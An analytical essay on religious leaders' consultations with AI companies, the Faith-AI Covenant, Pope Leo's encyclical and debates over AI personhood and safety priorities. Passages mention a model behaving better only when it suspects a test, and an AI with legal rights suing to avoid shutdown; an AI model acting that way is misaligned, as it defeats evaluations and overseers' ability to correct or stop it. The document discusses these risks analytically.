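Askell, Carlsmith and Olah, the constitution's main authors, thank 17 outside commenters by name. Three have a clear connection to religion, and all three are Catholic. Willison (2026) noticed in *Claude's new constitution* that two are clergy: Brendan McGuire, a Californian pastor with a master's degree in computer science and mathematics, and Paul Tighe, an Irish bishop trained in moral theology. The third is Brian Green, who teaches AI ethics at Santa Clara University. Tighe is also a senior official in the Vatican department for culture and education, which helped to write *Antiqua et nova*.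 News reports seem to exaggerate when they credit "a host of" religious leaders with helping to make the constitution.

The large meetings began after Anthropic published the constitution in January 2026, so they could affect only later versions. About 15 Christian thinkers came to San Francisco in late March. According to Scientific American's *The pope is warning about AI*, a meeting in late April included Jewish, Hindu, Latter-day Saint, Sikh and Greek Orthodox participants. Anthropic's *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that by 19 May the company had consulted people from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups.

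Much of the discussion was about how to form good character in a machine. Green told Jenkins, a reporter for Religion News Service, that participants had talked about the different "personas" a model can adopt, including bad ones that deny their mistakes or blame the user. One proposed remedy was to offer Claude something like the Catholic sacrament of confession. Training a model to admit mistakes without expecting punishment could be useful whether or not it has anything like a soul, because developers can correct a fault more easily if the model reports it.

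Anthropic also showed the visitors cases where Claude had become despondent. In one example, from a participant's notes published by AI and Faith, the model apologised for its "complete and utter failure" and ended the session. The participant wrote that the staff were visibly pained by some users' abuse of Claude.

### Suspicion about Anthropic's motives

The March meeting took place during Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Business Report (2026) says the Trump administration had blocked government departments and contractors from using the company's technology, and that the case was in court. Green says in the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics' *Can AI be a 'Child of God'?* that some of the Christians invited wondered at first whether Anthropic wanted political allies.

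Anthropic gained at least one religious ally in the dispute. Charles Camosy, the bioethicist who now advises the American bishops' AI task force, co-wrote a brief supporting the company, as The Philadelphia Inquirer reports. The brief doesn't show that the meetings persuaded him, since he may have agreed with the company's position anyway. But the bishops may want a second adviser with no history of supporting an AI company.

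Green rejects the charge of ethics washing. He told Scientific American that the staff seemed sincere, and that religious thinkers would quickly notice if they weren't. Carissa Véliz, an AI ethicist at Oxford, thinks it may make more sense to look at what companies do, and at the incentives in their business model, than to guess whether executives mean what they say. Véliz has the better argument, because sincere staff can collect good advice that their company later finds too expensive to follow. Even Green recalled participants asking, "what do we do with this information now that we have it".

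Another concern is that the company may influence its advisers more than they influence it. *Religious scholars met with Anthropic. What they heard stunned them* (2026), a New York Times investigation reprinted in The Salt Lake Tribune, draws on Elizabeth Dias's interviews with 20 religious and philosophical thinkers involved in Anthropic's efforts and with Christopher Olah, the co-founder who led the outreach. Dias found that Anthropic wanted moral wisdom to apply to its models and also wanted to raise the possibility that those models are conscious. Many participants arrived sceptical and left ready to take the idea seriously, and at least a few were fully persuaded.

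Anthropic may be right to raise the question, and scholars should change their minds when they see good evidence. But the company chose the evidence, and many participants signed nondisclosure agreements covering its unpublished research, so outsiders can't check what persuaded them. The change also matters for policy, because religious leaders who come to see Claude as a possible person may find it harder to defend opposing AI personhood, as the G20 Interfaith Forum's draft paper and the fraternity appeal to Pope Leo both do.

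The influence extends to churches as well as scholars. Chloe Lubinski, who leads Anthropic's work with religious traditions, took part in the August summit of four Protestant denominations in Nashville. Her session was about how a courageous and faithful response to AI would differ from a fearful one, according to Deseret News. Christians often contrast faith with fear, but an AI company benefits if churches come to think of opposition to AI as fear.

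### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic has described one experiment that came out of the meetings. In a session with scholars of neuroscience and character formation, participants repeatedly discussed how mentors can act as an external conscience when someone feels pressure to do wrong. Researchers then gave Claude a tool it could call during a task to get a brief reminder of its own ethical commitments. Claude tended to use the tool just before consequential actions, often noting that it had a conflict of interest. Anthropic reports "markedly lower rates of misaligned behavior" on several internal tests when it built the tool into Claude's decision process.

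This result addresses a central problem in AI safety, so the work is more than publicity. However, the company hasn't published the rates of misbehaviour, and it doesn't yet know whether the reminder's content helped or Claude only needed to pause. Researchers could find out by giving another copy of the model a tool that returns something irrelevant, such as the date. If misbehaviour fell just as much, the moral content would explain little of the improvement. A reminder about ethics could also make a model suspect that it is being tested and behave better for that reason, in which case the improvement might disappear in ordinary use.

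The link to religion is looser than it first appears, because the idea came from a session on neuroscience and character, and secular psychologists also know that mentors help people behave well. Anthropic also does not say that it has put the tool into the public version of Claude.

Advice on the constitution itself will be easier to trace, because at least one adviser has published it. Mois Navon, an Orthodox rabbi and former computer engineer, wrote a point-by-point critique at Anthropic's request. Navon (2026), in *Claude’s Constitution*, accepts the company's basic approach, which relies more on judgement than on rules, and finds support for it in the Bible and Talmud. But several of his points would make the document stricter:

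- Anthropic should grade known faults in Claude's behaviour from "annoying" to "lethal" and contain the lethal ones, perhaps by borrowing from the strictest level of the safety standard for car electronics.
- Explaining rules to Claude helps it apply them, but also gives it a way to argue that a rule doesn't apply. Navon compares this with the failures of King Solomon.
- The constitution gives Claude too much freedom to disagree with legitimate human authority. Claude should push back at times, as Abraham did with God over Sodom, but should otherwise defer to people with a broader view.
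- People should treat Claude as psychologically sensitive but not sentient.

In his second and third points, which concern human control, Navon draws on the Talmud to raise a worry that many AI safety researchers share. A model that understands the reasons for a safety rule may apply it intelligently in a new situation, or may find reasons not to follow it. His last point goes against the direction of Anthropic's discussions about consciousness, so he was evidently not just telling his hosts what they wanted to hear. Anthropic does not seem to have published a reply. When it next revises the constitution, anyone can compare the new text with his list.

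Other critics think the company asked for the wrong kind of advice. Cosmos Institute, which supports technologists interested in philosophy, counts more than a dozen of these meetings and objects that they dealt with Claude's character and hardly with the character of its users. Religious communities know a great deal about teaching people to judge for themselves, and a person who brings every hard decision to a chatbot may get less practice at judging. When the institute asked Jack Clark, another co-founder, whether Claude leaves its users better able to think without it, Clark said Anthropic had not measured that.

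### The Faith-AI Covenant

The Faith-AI Covenant, a separate project, aims to eventually produce a "set of norms or principles" that several companies will follow, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Tech is turning increasingly to religion*. Representatives of OpenAI and Anthropic met religious leaders in New York for its first roundtable on 30 April 2026. More meetings are planned before a summit in Abu Dhabi. Christian Daily International reports that the October meeting of African faith leaders in Nairobi was the third in the series.

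The range of faiths in New York was unusually wide. IBTimes UK's *New York Hosts Inaugural Faith-AI Covenant Roundtable* lists Baha'i, Sikh, Hindu, Muslim, Jewish, Buddhist, Latter-day Saint, Catholic, Orthodox and Protestant participants. They met under the Chatham House rule, which lets people repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it. The rule encourages frankness, but nobody can later hold OpenAI or Anthropic to anything its representative said.

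The organiser is the Interfaith Alliance for Safer Communities, based in Geneva. Religious leaders launched it in Abu Dhabi in November 2018, at first to protect children from online exploitation, according to Church Times' *United Arab Emirates hosts new interfaith group* (2018). It has since worked on extremism and human trafficking. Its partner for the covenant is Precognition, a London technology firm run by Joanna Shields, a former Google and Facebook executive who later became a British minister.

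The alliance's current funders are not publicly clear, but the Emirati state has supported it. Abu Dhabi's crown prince was patron of its 2018 forum, and the interior minister attended, according to the UAE Ministry of Interior's *Saif bin Zayed Witnesses Endorsement of Abu Dhabi Declaration by Religious Leaders* (2018). The United Arab Emirates also has a large financial interest in AI, and MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company, has put money into OpenAI. None of this shows that the government or its investments will influence the covenant, but the project should publish a list of its donors because it asks companies to be transparent.

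Shields argues that religious leaders are needed because "regulation can't keep up". That is a good argument if voluntary norms fill the gap until laws arrive, but if companies use the norms as a reason to oppose laws, the covenant could leave the public worse off. Rumman Chowdhury, who was a US science envoy for AI under President Biden, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the effort is a distraction at best. Dylan Baker, an engineer at the Distributed AI Research Institute, objected that such talks assume companies will build these systems and discuss only how to make the results good. Brian Boyd of the Future of Life Institute saw both public relations and "an earnest questioning" by some people in the companies.

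Agreement among the faiths will also be hard to reach. Rabbi Diana Gerson, who took part in New York, said that religious communities "see priorities differently". The easiest way to get a dozen faiths and several competing companies to sign one text is to make it general, but the Rome Call shows that companies can sign such a text without committing to anything specific.

### Testing how models treat religion

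Companies can find measurements harder to ignore than principles. The consortium formed by Brigham Young, Baylor, Notre Dame and Yeshiva universities tested how AI models handle religion. Religion Watch, citing Utah's Daily Herald, reports that models consistently left religious perspectives out of their answers, and that they subtly encouraged users to convert to some faiths and discouraged conversion to others. Nearly every model was biased in favour of Catholicism and against Jehovah's Witnesses. These summaries give the direction of the bias but not its size, which matters because a slight difference in tone is much less serious than advice to leave a religion.

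A tester could measure this kind of bias by changing only the name of the religion in a prompt. They could tell a model "I'm thinking of becoming a Catholic" and then, in a new conversation, "I'm thinking of becoming a Jehovah's Witness", repeat both many times, and compare how often the model encourages the user, gives warnings or suggests talking to family.

Some differences would be justified. Jehovah's Witnesses refuse blood transfusions, so a model that mentions this to a possible convert gives useful information. It would be biased if it warned about the demands of one religion but not about comparable demands in another. People of different faiths will disagree about which demands are comparable, so the scoring guide matters as much as the questions.

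A company could run such a test before each release and investigate any model that does worse than the last. It could also reward even-handed answers during training, or write a rule about conversion into a document like Claude's constitution. It would need to keep some of the test questions out of training. Otherwise the model could learn to answer the test questions fairly and stay biased on everything else.

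Gloo, a company in Colorado, has published more about its method. It wrote over 1,200 questions about seven areas of life, including health, finances, character and faith, based on principles from researchers at Harvard and Baylor. Another AI model then used a detailed rubric to score the answers. According to Deseret News, some models scored above 80 out of 100 on factual subjects such as finance and health, but the average score for character was 58. When Gloo asked questions from a Christian point of view, the average score for faith was 48. Models tended to call God a "higher power" and to describe prayer as "mindfulness".

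The score of 48 is better evidence that general-purpose models don't answer as Christians would than that they treat Christians unfairly. If a user asks whether Jesus rose from the dead and a model explains what Christians, Jews, Muslims and historians think, the answer may score low on a Christian rubric, though a Jewish user might find it exactly right. An AI judge may also be biased, which Gloo could check by asking people of several faiths to score a sample of the same answers.

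Gloo also has a commercial interest in the result. It is listed on Nasdaq and sells software and AI tools to churches, according to Christian Daily International's *Abundance or dystopia?* (2026). Low scores for OpenAI's models give those customers a reason to buy from Gloo. Gloo's head of technology, the former Intel chief executive Pat Gelsinger, says he wants the large companies to use the benchmark and doesn't see them as rivals. His *AI Is Being Formed. So Are We* describes two days at Anthropic with a small group of Christian leaders, theologians and technologists, so the Christians Anthropic consulted included an executive of a company that sells to churches.

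Larger faiths are likely to benefit most when AI companies seek religious advice. Fortune's *Tech leaders want to use religion to teach AI right from wrong* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has said ChatGPT should reflect a "weighted average, or whatever" of humanity's moral view. If views were weighted by number of believers, Jewish views would count for about 0.2% of the total and those of Jehovah's Witnesses for about half that. The article also cites an anthropologist's warning that bringing religion into AI can favour certain traditions and distort others.

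### Christopher Olah at the Vatican

Pope Leo's encyclical objects that a few people in companies are choosing the values of AI systems. Many people were therefore surprised when he chose Olah, a billionaire co-founder of one of those companies, to speak at the encyclical's launch on 25 May 2026. Leo presided over the presentation himself, which was unprecedented, and the panel also included theologians.

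Olah had been contacting religious thinkers since the previous autumn. He grew up among evangelicals in Toronto but later left Christianity. He leads research into what happens inside AI models, a subject the encyclical discusses. Green said that of everyone in the industry the Vatican could have chosen, Olah was "probably the right person", according to the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics' *Why is AI Company Anthropic Helping Launch Pope Leo XIV's Encyclical?*. Green was an adviser to Anthropic, so he is not a neutral judge, but it is hard to think of a better-qualified executive.

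Critics said before the launch that the Vatican was tacitly endorsing Anthropic. Paolo Carozza, a law professor at Notre Dame who chairs Meta's Oversight Board, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the partnership made him nervous and that he had no doubt the leading companies "would love to co-opt religious communities". Andrea Ciucci of the Pontifical Academy for Life replied that the people who create a technology have to bear responsibility for it, "so we need to talk to them". Ciucci's reply justifies talking to Olah but doesn't explain why that had to happen on a stage beside the pope.

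The better defence is the encyclical itself. Leo attacks the concentration of computing power in private companies and calls for strong laws, so contact with Anthropic clearly did not turn the document into an advertisement. But Anthropic presents itself as more cautious than its competitors, and criticism of the whole industry may hurt it less than it hurts them. The newspaper also suggested that Anthropic may have influenced the passage that says developers grow AI systems more than they build them, although many researchers outside the company use the same comparison. Without earlier drafts, nobody can tell whether the Vatican softened or left out anything after talking to companies.

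Olah (2026) said in *Address by Christopher Olah* that every leading AI lab, including his own, works under incentives that can conflict with doing the right thing, and he asked for "informed critics who will tell the labs when we are failing". He named three subjects where he thought the Church's voice was most needed: sharing the gains from AI with the world's poor, human flourishing, and the nature of AI models, in which his team finds states that "functionally mirror" joy, fear and grief.

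He did not mention superintelligence, loss of control or human extinction. The Salt Lake Tribune reported that he had been telling people privately that AI might help someone make biological weapons within 12 to 18 months. The encyclical also leaves out superintelligence, so Catholics who followed the launch heard little about the dangers that AI safety researchers fear most, even from a speaker who takes them seriously.

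### How to tell influence from ethics washing

Outsiders can't read executives' minds, but they can check how a consultation works. Five tests are fairly easy to apply.

| Test | Rome Call | Anthropic's meetings | Faith-AI Covenant |
|---|---|---|---|
| The advice is public | Yes, as general principles | Partly: some advisers, such as Navon, have published theirs | Not yet |
| The company records what it did in response | The document doesn't require it | One experiment, without figures | Not yet |
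| Advisers can criticise the company | Yes | Partly: many signed nondisclosure agreements | Partly: they can't say who said what |
| Advisers take no payment | No sign of payment | Anthropic provided hospitality, and whether it paid fees is unclear | Funders unclear |
| Smaller faiths take part | Some, but they joined later | Yes, after a first meeting with Christians only | Yes |

A recorded response is the most important of these. A company that publishes its advisers' recommendations and says which it accepted, which it rejected and why gives outsiders something to check. It doesn't have to agree with the advice. Anthropic might have good reasons to reject Navon's view that Claude has too much freedom to disagree, and a published explanation would show that someone had considered the view.

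Freedom to criticise needs some exceptions. A company can reasonably ask visitors to keep quiet about an unreleased model or a security flaw, but it should not be able to stop them from saying that it ignored their warning. One sentence in an agreement could protect that right, and a religious leader could refuse to attend without it.

Whether companies should pay advisers is less clear-cut, because a rabbi from a small congregation may be unable to give up a week's work without a fee, and a strict ban would favour advisers whose institutions already pay them. Publishing the amounts, or having an independent body pay, would deal with most of the problem. The same concern arises when an advocacy group funds religious work on AI, but an AI company has more money and more to gain.

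Inviting smaller faiths to take part won't be enough to protect them. Jehovah's Witnesses, one of the groups that models were biased against, generally stay out of interfaith activities and might decline to attend. A company can still test its models for bias against them and publish the scores.

A consultation could pass all five tests and still fail to address Baker's objection that nobody asks whether companies should build these systems. Anthropic has invited advice on Claude's character, which it can improve while continuing to develop more powerful models. Religious leaders who want to know how much influence they have could ask the company what evidence would make it delay its next model, and publish the answer.

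## How religious priorities can change the goals of AI safety

AI safety groups that want religious allies have to decide how far to accept those allies' priorities. Allies can change a movement's goals by adding demands, changing which demands come first, or ruling out some questions.

Suppose a coalition wants a state bill to make companies test their most powerful models for dangerous abilities. A church group joins and asks for a clause on chatbots that flirt with children. The coalition now has one more demand, and probably more votes. If the bill's sponsor can later save only the testing requirement or the chatbot clause, and the coalition chooses the chatbot clause, its priorities have changed. If the coalition also stops supporting research on whether AI systems could be conscious because its new partners think the answer is obvious, it has narrowed the range of questions it considers.

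Extra demands are easy to see and often worth accepting. A change in which demands come first is harder to notice, because the published list can stay the same. Questions that people have ruled out are the hardest to reopen, because people don't look for evidence on something they consider settled.

### The May 2025 letter to President Trump

The evangelical ministers Johnnie Moore and Samuel Rodriguez published their open letter to Trump on 21 May 2025. According to Perrigo's *With Letter to Trump, Evangelical Leaders Join the AI Debate*, Rodriguez had spoken at Trump's first inauguration, and Moore, the founder of a public relations firm, had served on an evangelical board during Trump's first campaign. Doug Clay, who heads the Assemblies of God, a large Pentecostal denomination, and Tim Clinton, president of the American Association of Christian Counselors, also signed. Another 28 people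 have added their names, including a retired Church of England vicar and a Latter-day Saint.

The signers want the United States to develop AI quickly for medicine and other practical uses. They oppose building "autonomous smarter-than-human machines that nobody knows how to control". They also ask Trump to convene an advisory council that includes ethicists and people of faith to consider what AI should do as well as what it can do.

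Much of the rest is about the need to "win the AI race", the only thing the signers encourage the United States to do. They add, "There is no alternative." They want the AI revolution to accelerate "responsibly", not slow down. They tell Trump that he leads the world "by Divine Providence to also guide AI", and that God has positioned him for "such a time as this", a phrase from the Book of Esther.

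The Future of Life Institute (FLI) hosts the letter, *Christianity in the Age of AI* (2025), on its website, and its representatives shared it with journalists. The launch took place at a conference at the Catholic University of America, where FLI's co-founder Max Tegmark joined Moore on a panel that an FLI employee moderated. There is no public evidence that FLI wrote the letter, but the letter's main distinction is almost the same as one Tegmark had urged the Catholic Church to draw seven months earlier. Speaking at the Vatican, he called for a clear line between helpful AI tools and a "digital god" that people could lose control of, according to FLI.

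The partnership gained a hearing for that distinction in the White House, even though Perrigo describes an AI team there full of advisers who dismissed the risk that a smarter-than-human system might escape human control. Those advisers could easily ignore FLI, but pastors who had supported the president were harder to write off as opponents.

FLI conceded a lot in return, since many people in AI safety think the race is itself a major cause of danger. The letter isn't strictly contradictory, because a country could lead the world in medical AI without building a superintelligence. However, the signers don't explain what the United States should do if China is about to build one. An official could quote "We must win" to support building it first, or the warning against "a victory at any cost" to support holding back. The signers also insist on the race, which rules out asking whether everyone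 should slow down.

The appeal to providence creates a different problem. A Muslim or a Democrat who fears uncontrollable AI would struggle to sign a letter that credits God with Trump's role in AI. And Trump supporters who believe God chose him to guide AI will find it harder to say that he is guiding it badly. *God, Humanity and AI* (Jones, 2025), an essay apparently by FLI's religions lead, mentions the letter's "America First mindset" without criticising it.

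The letter had little visible effect on policy, and Trump signed his order against state AI laws seven months later. It may have affected the alliance more. In March 2026 Moore endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), a set of 33 principles from the Future of Life Institute. One principle, "No Superintelligence Race", would prohibit superintelligence on nearly the same conditions as the institute's 2025 Statement on Superintelligence, so for Moore, at least, the letter's language about the race was not final.

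### What religious groups ask for

The table compares six prominent religious texts from 2025 and 2026. "Frontier models" are the most advanced AI models. A dash means the demand is not one of the text's main points.

| Text | Child protection | Work | Weapons | AI personhood | Testing of frontier models | Limits on superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evangelical letter to Trump, May 2025 | – | Warns against a world that no longer needs work | – | – | – | No machines that nobody can control |
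| Letter against the moratorium on state laws, June 2025 | Yes | Yes | – | – | – | – |
| Rome interfaith statement, October 2025 | – | – | – | – | Independent evaluation | None until safe, controllable and publicly wanted |
| *Magnifica humanitas*, May 2026 | Concern for vulnerable people | Yes | Yes | – | Independent oversight in general | – |
| G20 Interfaith Forum draft, 2026 | Yes | Working conditions | Ban on autonomous weapons | Against | Only for young people's safety | – |
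| "Against Personhood for AI", December 2026 | Cites harm to the young | – | – | Against | – | – |

Only two of the six texts include a limit on superintelligence, and both date from 2025. This sample is too small to prove a trend, but it shows no sign that religious groups are focusing more on the most extreme risks as they learn more about AI.

Some of the concerns that religious groups add to AI safety are valuable in their own right. In *Magnifica Humanitas*, Pope Leo criticises a "culture of power" and writes about the digital workers whose hidden labour goes into AI products. *What Does ChatGPT Have to Do With Slavery?* (McKeown, 2026) reports that a Catholic theologian called the discussion of these workers "prophetic". AI safety researchers seldom discuss them. Religious groups also describe children's safety in terms that many other people accept. In Telefono Azzurro's *The Dignity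 of Children and Adolescents in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, the signers describe a "sacred duty" that faith communities share with governments, companies and teachers.

Several concerns that are central to AI safety are missing from the table because none of the six texts makes them a main demand:

- keeping AI from helping people to make biological weapons;
- protecting the most powerful models from theft;
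- controlling how far companies let AI systems develop their own successors;
- finding out whether a model behaves well only when it suspects a test;
- making sure that people can shut a system down.

Moore and Rodriguez come closest to the first of these when they ask the government to stop "nefarious actors" from using AI, but they give no details.

The gap reflects what religious groups notice first. The G20 Interfaith Forum's *AI Innovation and Human Dignity Discussion Draft* (2026) says that religious leaders' warnings about AI concern relationships, spiritual life, religious freedom, personhood, the environment and warfare. Chow lists similar concerns among Christian leaders in 2025: family, relationships, labour and the church. Even Secure AI Now, the Alliance for Secure AI's website, lists "personhood, work, surveillance, justice" as the questions at stake for clergy, although its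 handbook for pastors is about AI safety.

These priorities can also change which technical work AI companies do first. Leaders at the October 2025 summit in Rome planned to grade chatbots on how they treat faith and protect children. One of them expected many failing grades and told Deseret News that the scores for how chatbots talk to children would be "harsh". Suppose an AI company has ten testers, and bad grades lead it to move five from biological weapons to conversations with children. Parents have good reason to want those tests, but the company would know less about a danger that could kill far more people. It could avoid the trade-off by hiring five more testers.

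The Southern Baptists have shifted their emphasis in a different way, towards using AI well. In 2019 their public policy commission, the ERLC, said that technology should never usurp the dominion God gave to humanity, which at least raised the question of what people should build. Its 39-page guide *The Work of Our Hands*, published in September 2025, starts from the premise that AI "is here to stay". According to Public Square Magazine's *The Soul Beyond the Algorithm*, the guide advises church leaders to use AI to complement human ministry and warns them about shortcuts in preparing sermons. That is sensible advice for a pastor, but it doesn't address which systems should exist.

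Specialists can help fill the gap by changing which dangers a religious gathering identifies. Religion Watch's *On/File* describes how a religious institution convened about 200 people, including 30 Nobel laureates and around 20 leading AI researchers. The group's text covers AI in nuclear weapons systems, cyberattacks on infrastructure and the loss of human judgement in a crisis.

### Does providence make AI safety unnecessary?

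Some Christian beliefs would weaken the case for AI safety if believers applied them strictly. Ozy Brennan, an atheist, makes this argument in *Christians and effective altruism* while reviewing *All The Lives You Can Change*, a book that introduces effective altruism to Christians. Brennan thinks most people in AI safety hold three beliefs, each of which a Christian has reasons to doubt: that it is extremely difficult to give an AI safe goals, that failure could kill everyone, and that human extinction would destroy all or nearly all value in the universe.

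Christians believe they know how human history will end, and that ending does not involve an AI releasing a pathogen. They also believe that a better world will begin when this one ends. Most of them think morality is a fact about the universe, whereas a secular person may think it is a fact about human minds. Brennan argues that if morality is a fact about the universe, the right goals for an AI differ in kind from the many wrong goals that resemble them, which should make alignment easier.

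The argument about extinction is sound but limited. If God has promised that people will be alive when Christ returns, AI can't kill everyone first, though the promise is compatible with almost any smaller disaster. The Black Death killed perhaps a third of Europe's people, and Christians did not conclude that God had broken a promise. Existential risk also includes a permanent loss of humanity's prospects, and the creeds don't rule out centuries of tyranny. Brennan accepts this and suggests that Christians who work on AI should focus on the risk that one set of values becomes permanent or that people gradually lose power to machines.

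Christians who believe that providence rules out human extinction could still find AI safety worth funding. Suppose a $5 million project reduces by one in a million the chance of an AI disaster that would kill a billion people. On average, it would save 1,000 lives at $5,000 each, which is roughly what a very good malaria charity spends to save a life. The project's figures are invented, but they show that the case for funding AI safety doesn't have to depend on extinction or future generations. Belief in providence does, however, remove the argument that AI safety matters more than everything else put together.

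Brennan's claim about alignment is weaker. If morality is objective, people may find it easier to agree on what goals an AI should have, and a very capable system might even work out some of them itself. Developers would still need a training method that makes the system pursue those goals, and a way to check that the training had worked. Christians have a particular reason to see that knowing what is good is not enough, because they believe that people, and in many traditions fallen angels, know it and choose otherwise. One reader of Brennan's essay also rejected the claim and thought a superintelligence might turn out to be the Antichrist.

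The book's reply is that God may prevent extinction through people's own work. Brennan objects that if God will never allow extinction, no one person's work affects whether it happens. Someone who does the work anyway, in case God wants to use it, could justify almost any career in the same way. This is a good objection to giving AI safety priority, but it is less persuasive as a reason to do nothing, because an outcome can be certain and still depend on people doing the work.

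### A priest's case for preventing extinction

*Called to Share the Father's Love for Humanity's Future* rejects the idea that extinction is impossible, the same belief found in Brennan, though it doesn't mention him. The Catholic priest who wrote it trained in electronic engineering and was writing a doctorate in theology at Durham University. He argues that before the first atomic bomb in 1945, no generation could do much to end human history, so trusting God with the future was enough. Humans now have the power to destroy themselves, a possibility nobody could have considered when the Church formed its doctrines.

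He then argues that the date of the end may not be fixed. Many early Christian writers thought human conduct could bring the end closer or put it off, and Tertullian wrote that Christians prayed for its delay. If God has left the timing partly to people, they can help history reach its purpose, but they can also fail. The priest compares humanity to a young believer who has a vocation and is free to waste it. He warns against treating Christ's return as "history's safety net in case of man-made calamity". He also sees a positive reason to act in God's love for descendants who could live, pray and make music for thousands of years.

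A commenter who had been raised Catholic replied that the creeds rule this out, because they say Christ will come to judge the living as well as the dead, so some people must still be alive. The priest answered that theologians have long reconciled providence with individuals' freedom to fail, and that people of deep faith still look both ways before crossing the street. The commenter thought the two cases were different, because scripture warns that some individuals will be lost but promises that humanity will be there at the end.

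The commenter seems to be right about the texts, and the priest's proposal would need a larger change in doctrine than he suggests. But the priest's practical conclusion doesn't depend on that change. A Christian who is sure that humanity will last can still have a duty to protect billions of people from a disaster, because no creed contains a promise that they will survive it. Pastors may find this duty easier to preach than a new theory about the end of the world.

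### The image of God and AI consciousness

The doctrine of the image of God supports a different argument. In this argument, only humans bear God's image, and bearing it is what makes someone a person, so no machine can be a person, however capable it becomes. Some believers extend this to the machine's mind. The Religious Freedom Institute's *Our Words Must Reflect the Sacred Divide* quotes a writer who says that created human freedom and reason "can never apply to AI functions".

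The doctrine can settle who bears God's image, but three other questions are easy to confuse with that one:

- Can an AI system have experiences, such as pain?
- If it can, do people owe it anything for its own sake?
- Should the law treat it as a person?

Animals show why the answers can differ. Most Christians think that a dog does not bear God's image, but that it can feel pain and that torturing it is wrong. So they accept that something can suffer, and deserve some protection, without being a person. An article in Commonweal argues that if sentience always brought personhood, people would have to treat animals very differently, and that if it doesn't, a sentient AI would not necessarily be a person.

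Legal personhood is also a separate question, since companies are legal persons and nobody thinks they have souls. Turner (2023) sees no especially good reason to treat any one meaning of "person" as more basic than the others. A Christian can therefore believe that no machine bears God's image and still not know whether one could suffer.

The claim that a machine can't have a soul also faces a theological objection. Alan Turing, the computing pioneer, argued in 1950 that this claim limits what God can do, since God could presumably give a soul to whatever God chose. Christianity Today (2019) reports that Russell Moore, who led the Southern Baptist commission when it released its statement on AI, once put a related question to his ethics students, asking whether Christians could baptise robots or cyborgs.

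### "Against Personhood for AI"

Religious leaders opposed legal personhood for AI in a December 2026 statement called "Against Personhood for AI". The Faith Family Technology network organised the statement after proposals in Delaware and Argentina to recognise companies run by AI systems. The Institute for Family Studies, a research organisation in Virginia, sponsors the network, according to *Several US bishops protest legal ‘personhood’ for AI* (Gina Christian, 2026).

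Reports differ on how many people signed the statement against AI personhood. Crossmap News' *Religious leaders join pushback against AI personhood* (2026) gives more than 200 clergy, theologians and interfaith leaders, while Catholic World Report's *Archbishops, Catholic leaders sign letter rejecting ‘AI personhood’* (2026) gives nearly 150 people in all. More people may have signed between the two counts. The signers include Catholics, Protestants, Jews and Muslims, along with staff of Microsoft, Google and OpenAI. Fifteen are Catholic bishops, according to Catholic Culture's *15 US bishops sign statement against personhood for AI*. Pope Leo had already warned on 30 October against giving AI agents legal personhood or rights, as AFPBB News (2026) reported.

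The signers call AI personhood a "category error". They argue that personhood belongs to living beings and that many of their traditions trace it to an immortal soul or a breath of life from God. In their view, AI systems are "made, not born", and a humanlike personality doesn't make a model a person. Gazeta do Povo's *Religiões assinam carta contra personalidade jurídica para inteligência artificial* (2026) reports that they also deny that AI has consciousness, though the passages other outlets quote are about personhood.

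The Catholic leaders also give three practical reasons, according to INFOVATICANA's *Cordileone, Golka y otros líderes católicos de EE. UU. firman una carta* (2026). AI companies could escape responsibility for their products, romantic relationships with machines could come to seem normal, and people who equate intelligence with personhood could dehumanise those with mental disabilities.

The argument about responsibility is the most convincing and needs no theology. Suppose someone sets up a company with $1,000 and puts an AI system in charge. The system defrauds customers of $10 million. If the law holds only the AI-run company responsible, the customers share $1,000 and the people who built and launched the system pay nothing. Lawmakers could require insurance or also hold the developer responsible, but refusing the new status is simpler.

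Legal personhood would make AI systems harder for people to control, which gives AI safety groups another reason to oppose it. A system that could own property and sign contracts could pay for its own computers, and one with legal rights could ask a court to stop anyone from switching it off. This reason doesn't appear in the published accounts of the statement.

The argument about disability is good against anyone who bases personhood on intelligence, but not against people who think the ability to suffer is what matters, since people with severe mental disabilities can plainly suffer.

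Opposition to AI personhood is not only religious. *Tool or Colleague?*, subtitled "The Case against Personhood for AI", starts from a 2017 resolution in which the European Parliament suggested considering a specific legal status for robots. *Legal Personhood of Potential People* identifies Idaho as the first American state to enact a law against AI personhood, in July 2022.

### The case for keeping the question open

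Most people who want to keep the question of AI consciousness open don't claim that current systems are conscious. Philosophers such as Jeff Sebo argue that a realistic chance of consciousness is enough to justify some precautions. A developer can run millions of copies of a model, so if one copy could suffer, a mistake could harm millions. People have also often misjudged whose suffering counts when recognizing it would cost them money.

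Sceptics have good reason to distrust what chatbots say about themselves. As Commonweal explains, human brains tend to connect fluent speech with fluent thought, so people readily see a mind in a chatbot that writes well. A model trained on human writing will also describe feelings whether or not it has any. This doesn't rule out that an AI system could ever have experiences, and researchers would have to look inside the models to learn more.

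Lawmakers can act before that research is done, because a state can refuse to make AI systems legal persons now and change the law if strong evidence appears. A religious body that has declared the question settled in principle would find it much harder to change its position, and an AI safety coalition that adopted the same position might stop supporting the research.

FLI's 2026 declaration rejects legal personhood for AI systems but adds that developers should not design them "such that they deserve personhood". This wording implies that a system could deserve it, and developers could not follow the rule without studying what would make a system deserving. The principle that Moore and other religious leaders endorsed therefore leaves open whether AI could deserve personhood, a question many of them consider settled.

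### Buddhist, Hindu, Muslim and Jewish positions

The argument from the image of God doesn't apply easily to every religion. Buddhists don't believe in a creator whose image humans could bear, and they deny that anyone has a permanent self. A Buddhist is more likely to ask whether an AI system can suffer. Many Hindus believe that animals also have souls, so they don't distinguish humans as sharply from other animals. Muslims believe that God breathed life into the first human and gave humanity a special dignity, which may explain why some could sign a statement that mentions a divine breath.

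Jewish tradition shares the doctrine of the image of God but also has old stories about artificial people. In the Talmud, a rabbi creates a man who cannot speak, and a later rabbi discussed whether such a being could count towards the ten men needed for communal prayer. Mois Navon, the rabbi who advised Anthropic, recommends treating Claude as psychologically sensitive but not sentient.

The religions also want different things from AI. The essays that the Future of Life Institute has published by religious thinkers give some examples, though each speaks only for its author:

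- A Buddhist writer warns against a future of "nearly effortless satisfaction and frictionless choice".
- A Muslim writer wants individuals and communities to keep the option of refusing AI in their infrastructure and institutions.
- A Hindu writer hopes that AI will improve human welfare, promote sustainability and "advance spiritual evolution".
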